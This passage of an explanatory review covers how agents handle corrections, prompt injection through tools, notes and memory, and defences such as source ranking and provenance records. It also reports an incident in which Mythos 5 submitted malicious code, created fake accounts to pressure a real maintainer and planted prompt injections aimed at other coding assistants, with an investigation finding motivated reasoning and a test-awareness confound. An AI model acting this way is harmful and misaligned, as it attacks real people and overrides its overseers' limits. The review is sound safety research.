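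During training, $f$ is often zero. In Klissarov and colleagues' method, the teacher comments only after a program has rejected the answer, so the student never receives an objection to a right answer. Its rewards therefore give it no reason to avoid changing its answer whenever someone objects. That rule fails when a user is mistaken, and it fails completely when someone deliberately objects to right answers. The student may well have learned something better, since the content of the comments also helped it, but its training gave it no reason to check whether an objection was justified.

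The obvious remedy is to include mistaken objections in training and reward the agent for keeping a right answer. Song and colleagues' set-up partly does this, because their critic comments on every first attempt and has no reference solution. When it wrongly criticises a correct answer, a learner that accepts the criticism loses reward on its second attempt. They didn't test whether their learner became harder to mislead. Too much of this training could bring back the problem in *Feedback Friction*, where models kept wrong answers despite accurate explanations.

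Better critics would also help, because they lower $f$ and so let the agent safely accept more of what they say. Tayal and colleagues report that models trained specifically as critics consistently do better than a model that criticises its own work, which tends to miss the errors it makes. An agent can also check a correction against the world before acting on it, as TRACE does with possible requirements in film recommendations.

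### Instructions planted by others

Checking facts doesn't protect an agent from a planted instruction. If a household robot is told "The bowls are in the left-hand cupboard", it can open the cupboard and look. But if it finds a note on the fridge that reads "Robot: throw the bowls away", there is no factual claim to check. Whether the robot should obey depends on who wrote the note, and it can't find that out by looking around the kitchen.

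Language-model agents face this problem constantly, because they read web pages, files and the output of other programs, all of which arrive as text alongside the user's request. An attacker who can put a sentence into any of these sources can try to give the agent a new task, an attack known as *prompt injection*. If the agent keeps notes, a planted sentence can end up in its memory and influence later sessions. An agent that has learned to act on every sentence that sounds useful is an easy target, because planted sentences can sound useful too.

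Tayal and colleagues' survey mentions an attack through an agent's tools that worked 96.7% of the time on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who got past all eight defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. These figures are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed against current models, but the second result is still a good reason not to judge a defence by attacks its designers already know.

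Developers can train a model to rank its sources, so that instructions from the developer and the user override anything it reads in a web page. They can also train it on examples of attacks, or design the system so that outside text can't trigger certain actions. Tayal and colleagues argue that each of these defences covers only part of the problem, and that agents also need a reliable record of where each piece of feedback came from. Such a record would let an agent treat a stranger's note differently from a request by its owner, though it wouldn't make the agent's sources honest.

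### Facts that changed the answers but not the conduct

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried prompt injection, planting text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. In its reasoning, it had described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise.

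An obvious explanation is that the model didn't know it was dealing with a real person. The institute tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code and simulated everything that followed, so that it could do no harm. When a long task fills a model's prompt, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

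The edits didn't lower the attack rate, and Mythos 5 attacked in every run even with all 16 in place. But the model had clearly taken in the information. When the researchers stopped the task and asked about the situation, with only about four edits it said more than half the time that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person.

The edits had a large influence on the model's answers but none on whether it attacked. Unlike the robots that ignored their instructions, the model couldn't get the same information from the scene. It behaved more like π0.5, which registered where the bottle was but still reached for its old location. Disbelief is also unlikely to explain the result, since the model accepted the same information when asked about it.

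A direct order worked much better than facts. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That 12% rate is still high for such an explicit order. However, the order was in the model's summary, and such limits would normally appear in the user's request, so an order placed there might work better.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 showed a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of finishing the task biased its conclusions. For example, it took a file with instructions for AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one that they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated other incidents, in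 which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Both accounts rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

Other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The institute then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though GPT-6 Astra usually said that the results it was getting were fabricated. The rate was 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5. Those two models may have learned to act on what they know about their targets. However, recent Claude models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from that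 suspicion.
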